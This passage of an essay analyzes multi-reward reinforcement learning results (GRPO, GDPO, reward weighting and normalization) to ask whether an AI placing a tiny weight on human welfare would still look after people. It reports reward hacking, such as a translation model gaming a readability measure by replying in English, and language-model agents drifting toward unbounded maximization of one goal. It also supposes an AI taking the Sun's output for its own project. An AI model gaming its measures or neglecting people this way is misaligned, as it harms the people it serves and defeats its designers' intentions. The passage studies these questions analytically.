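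| Length weight | Over-long answers, GRPO | Over-long answers, GDPO | Correct answers, GRPO | Correct answers, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 52.1% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 53.3% | 54.7% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively, under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. The test had 30 problems with 16 answers each, so 0.2 points is about one answer, and the GRPO differences could easily be due to chance. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. Even at that weight, training removed about 96 percent as many over-long answers as it did at full weight.

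Liu and colleagues attribute this to short answers being much easier to learn than solving hard problems. When they trained a smaller model with equal weights on correctness and length, it earned nearly all the available length points within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. Training had 400 steps left, so a smaller weight on length could presumably have led to the same length score by the end.

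The length weight did affect how much accuracy the model gave up. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent as the weight fell to a quarter, while answers stayed almost as short.

GDPO's separate division also partly offsets a reduced weight. Suppose 15 answers in a group are short and one is too long. The standard deviation is small, so the long answer gets a length score of −3.75. A weight of 0.25 reduces this to −0.94, which is about what a wrong answer gets for correctness when half the group is right. The rarer over-long answers become, the more GDPO penalizes each one. At a weight of a trillionth, however, the long answer would lose less than four trillionths of a point, and the combined score would depend practically entirely on correctness.

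The weight mattered much more in another set of runs, where Liu and colleagues gave the length point only to answers that were also correct. Under GRPO, the share of over-long AIME answers rose with every cut in the weight, from 29.2 percent at a weight of 1 to 51.2 percent at 0.25. Under GDPO, it rose from 12.3 to 32.8 percent, with nearly all of the increase between weights of 1 and 0.75.

This suggests that a goal can survive a cut in its weight if it is easy to achieve alongside the others. Human welfare might be such a goal if the AI could look after people somewhere that didn't interfere with its project. But leaving the Earth its sunlight is not easy to combine with a project that needs that power.

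The weights in these experiments also determine how strongly each reward changes the model during training, not how much the model itself values each goal. A child whose parents rarely mention table manners may still end up eating tidily out of habit, without caring about tidiness. Likewise, a model trained with a length weight of 0.25 might write short answers without trading length against accuracy at four to one, or at any other rate. To measure any such trade-off, researchers would have to offer the model choices, such as between a short answer and a longer one that is more likely to be right.

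### When the smaller reward loses out

Liu and colleagues also report an opposing result in the same paper. They trained models to call external tools, such as a search engine, in a required format. The reward for choosing the right tool and settings ranged from −3 to 3, while the reward for the format was 0 or 1, so the format reward's range was a sixth as large.

Before training, their smaller model used the correct format 4.7 percent of the time. GRPO raised this to 76 percent and GDPO to 81 percent. But when the researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model averaged 0 percent over five runs, though it still learned to call tools almost as accurately as under ordinary GRPO.

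The small reward for the format can't fully explain why the model ignored it, because a model trained with ordinary GRPO learned the format with the same two reward ranges. Liu and colleagues left out the division but kept the same ranges, and they describe the failure as a sign that this change can make training unstable.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examined the same task and two rewards more closely, using ordinary GRPO and equal weights. Correctness rose quickly and leveled off after 25 to 30 steps. The format reward stayed near zero until then and started to rise only afterward, so the model did learn the smaller reward, but late.

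The division may have made the difference. Once every answer in a group is about equally correct, most of the remaining variation comes from the format, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. Without the division, the format differences stay small, and Liu and colleagues stopped after 100 steps. In work by He and colleagues, models learned the format sooner because training continually raised the weight of whichever reward varied more relative to its average.

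Models can learn formats quickly. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare answers by writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. The format reward leveled off after about 50 steps, while the rewards for correct verdicts, good discussion and efficiency were still improving. But the model had already learned to imitate thousands of examples in the right format. How quickly a model learns a goal depends a lot on what it can already do, as well as on the size of the reward.

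There is a mathematical reason to expect size to matter. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how closely GRPO's scores follow each reward. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between a reward and the final score is

σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Multiplying a reward by a weight multiplies its standard deviation by the same amount. If two rewards varied equally and one then got a weight of a trillionth, its correlation with the score would be about a trillionth.

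Another test of this used translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability scores varied more, and GRPO improved them at the expense of accuracy. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, replying in simple English instead. One such reply scored 0.99 on the readability measure.

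That model's average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With each reward normalized separately, both scores improved slightly over the original model's, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, compared each trained model's translations with the original model's. It preferred the separately normalized model's translations 69 percent of the time and the GRPO model's only 36 percent of the time. The readability measure was also badly flawed, since it rewarded text in the wrong language. The GRPO model therefore strongly pursued a bad measure, while the accuracy measure that would have corrected it had too little influence.

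Another of their experiments is less relevant because its goals did not compete. A program chose repeatedly among 50 options and received three rewards, with random noise of 10, 1 and 0.1. The same option was best for all three. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noise in the noisiest reward hid what the program could have learned from the others.

A reward's influence can therefore differ from the weight its designers chose. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards accounts for 91 percent of the variation that GRPO divides by. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning safe routes, warns that this division can distort the priorities designers express through the sizes of rewards.

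Even a large change in weight can have a modest effect. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate, concise and clear answers to math problems. Tripling the weight on conciseness relative to accuracy shortened the average answer from 701 to 650 tokens under GRPO. Under two other training methods, the average fell from 837 to 676 tokens and from 677 to 565.

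These other methods produced longer answers with an intermediate weight than with the lowest one, so length didn't fall steadily as the weight rose. Lu and colleagues also tripled the weight on clarity relative to accuracy, and favoring clear, step-by-step reasoning may have kept answers from getting much shorter.

### Goals that are nearly achieved

A reward can keep shaping a model after the model has earned almost all of it. In Liu and colleagues' equal-weight run, nearly every answer was soon within the length limit, but GDPO kept shortening the longest ones. This is a little like the AI that keeps working to make sure its one car is pink.

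Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, argue that this wastes training on goals that need little more of it. They multiply each reward's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the average reward is to its maximum, and γ sets how strong the discount is. If the model already earns 96 percent of the length reward and γ is 0.5, the length weight falls to a fifth of what it was.

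The discount raised accuracy on mathematics problems in 12 of 15 comparisons with GDPO. It also raised the share of over-long answers in 10 of them, although that share never went above 1.7 percent.

The discount had a bigger effect in a test where shorter answers always earned more, even below the limit. A model trained with GDPO averaged 333 tokens per answer and got 22.8 percent of problems right. With the discount, answers averaged 459 tokens and accuracy was 26.6 percent. GDPO had apparently shortened answers well past the point where brevity was worth the loss in accuracy.

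An AI that maximizes a fixed A + wH wouldn't apply such a discount. It may do less for people as H gets harder to raise, but w stays the same. Gentle pursuit of a nearly achieved goal would have to come from the shape of H or from a different way of making decisions.

### When the main reward is tied

A small weight in training sometimes disappears. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model on 30 AIME problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. A solution scored 1 point if it reached the most common answer and −1 otherwise. Solutions with the most common answer also gained or lost up to 0.05 points depending on features of the reasoning, such as how confident the model was at each step.

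When all eight solutions reach the same answer, the main reward is the same for all of them, and only the small one differs. GRPO subtracts the average, which removes the main reward. The score of each solution is then

λb / (λs + ε)

where λ is the weight on the small reward, b is how far a solution is above the average on it, and s is its standard deviation before weighting. The last term, ε, is a millionth, which the program adds so that it never divides by zero.

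Gwak and Ritter used a weight of 0.1, which makes ε negligible. The two λs then cancel, leaving b/s, and the small reward has the same effect as it would with a weight of 1. When the solutions give different answers, the weight generally doesn't cancel, and the main reward matters much more.

Gwak and Ritter's experiment is a good small model of the view that the weight on human welfare sets only the budget for people. Once the AI has set that budget, any design for people suits its project equally well, just as all the solutions in a group can reach the same answer. A faint preference can then determine the whole choice. In the experiment, that preference was a small reward, and two versions of it each raised average accuracy across four sets of problems by about two percentage points.

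But at a weight of a trillionth, ε would be far larger than λs, and the small reward would have less than a millionth of its former effect. With this ε, the cancellation starts to fail at a weight of about a hundred-thousandth. Like the temperature in softmax, ε is a fixed amount, and a weighted difference much smaller than it has little effect. An AI that compared its options without any such amount would still choose according to the faint preference, however small the weight.

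Experiments with weights between 0.1 and 1 can't show which of these an AI would resemble if it placed a trillionth of its concern on people. Getting from 1 to a trillionth takes about forty halvings. Liu and colleagues halved their weight twice, and over-long answers had already begun to increase by the second halving.

### Language models with several goals at once

Models also have to balance goals after training, when they work on long tasks. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how language models do this over many steps. At first, the models seemed to respect several goals and to stop pursuing a goal once it was sufficiently met. As the runs went on, particularly those with more than one goal, the models drifted toward raising a single measure without limit.

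The failures began at different times in different runs, and a model could become fixed on either of two goals. The goals' relative priority alone can't explain which one it fixed on. The models also did not become more moderate in pursuing their remaining goals, which counts against the hope that an AI with many aims would naturally be moderate about each.

This kind of drift could be bad for people in two ways. An AI might lose its slight concern for them during a long project, or it might fixate on them and push its measure of their welfare to an extreme. However, the models in this study are much less capable than today's best models, and a system that loses track of its goals over a long run is a poor guide to one that competently pursues a fixed utility function.

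### How much donors look into charities

Another way to study the question is to look at people, who care only slightly about many of their goals. Many people who give to charity, for example, would rather their donation did more good than less, but spend little time finding out where it would do more.

*Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces for the Voluntary Carbon Market* (2022) reports that Krasteva and Yildirim found few people look into a charity before donating, mainly because finding and understanding the information takes effort. This fits the theory that people search only when the expected benefit justifies the effort. If someone plans to give $20 and an hour of reading would lead them to a charity that does 50% more good, the hour adds about $10 worth of good, and many people would rather keep the hour. If they plan to give $2,000, the same hour adds about $1,000 worth.

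If donors do little research because it takes effort, making it easier should lead them to do more, even if they care no more than before. The $20 donor has a reason to spend a minute reading a clear summary but not an hour reading annual reports. Krasteva and Yildirim therefore recommend that charities communicate better on their websites.

But low effort alone doesn't show that low priority caused it. Someone may donate because a friend asked or because giving feels good, without caring much about the results. Donors also can't fully monitor what a charity does with their money, so they may doubt that an hour of research would tell them much.

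A better test would be whether larger givers do more research when the information is equally easy to get. Even that would compare donors' budgets rather than the weight they put on the cause. A billionaire who gives a million dollars may care less about the cause than a nurse who gives a hundred. The billionaire can also pay someone else to do the research, which makes searching easier however much they care.

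Donors are likely to be a poor guide to a superintelligence in any case, because human attention is scarce. Somebody who spends an evening comparing charities can't spend it with their children. An AI could look for ways to help people without interrupting its other work, giving up only the energy the search used. In the earlier example, the AI with the Sun's output and a weight of a trillionth still considered far more options than all the donors in history put together.
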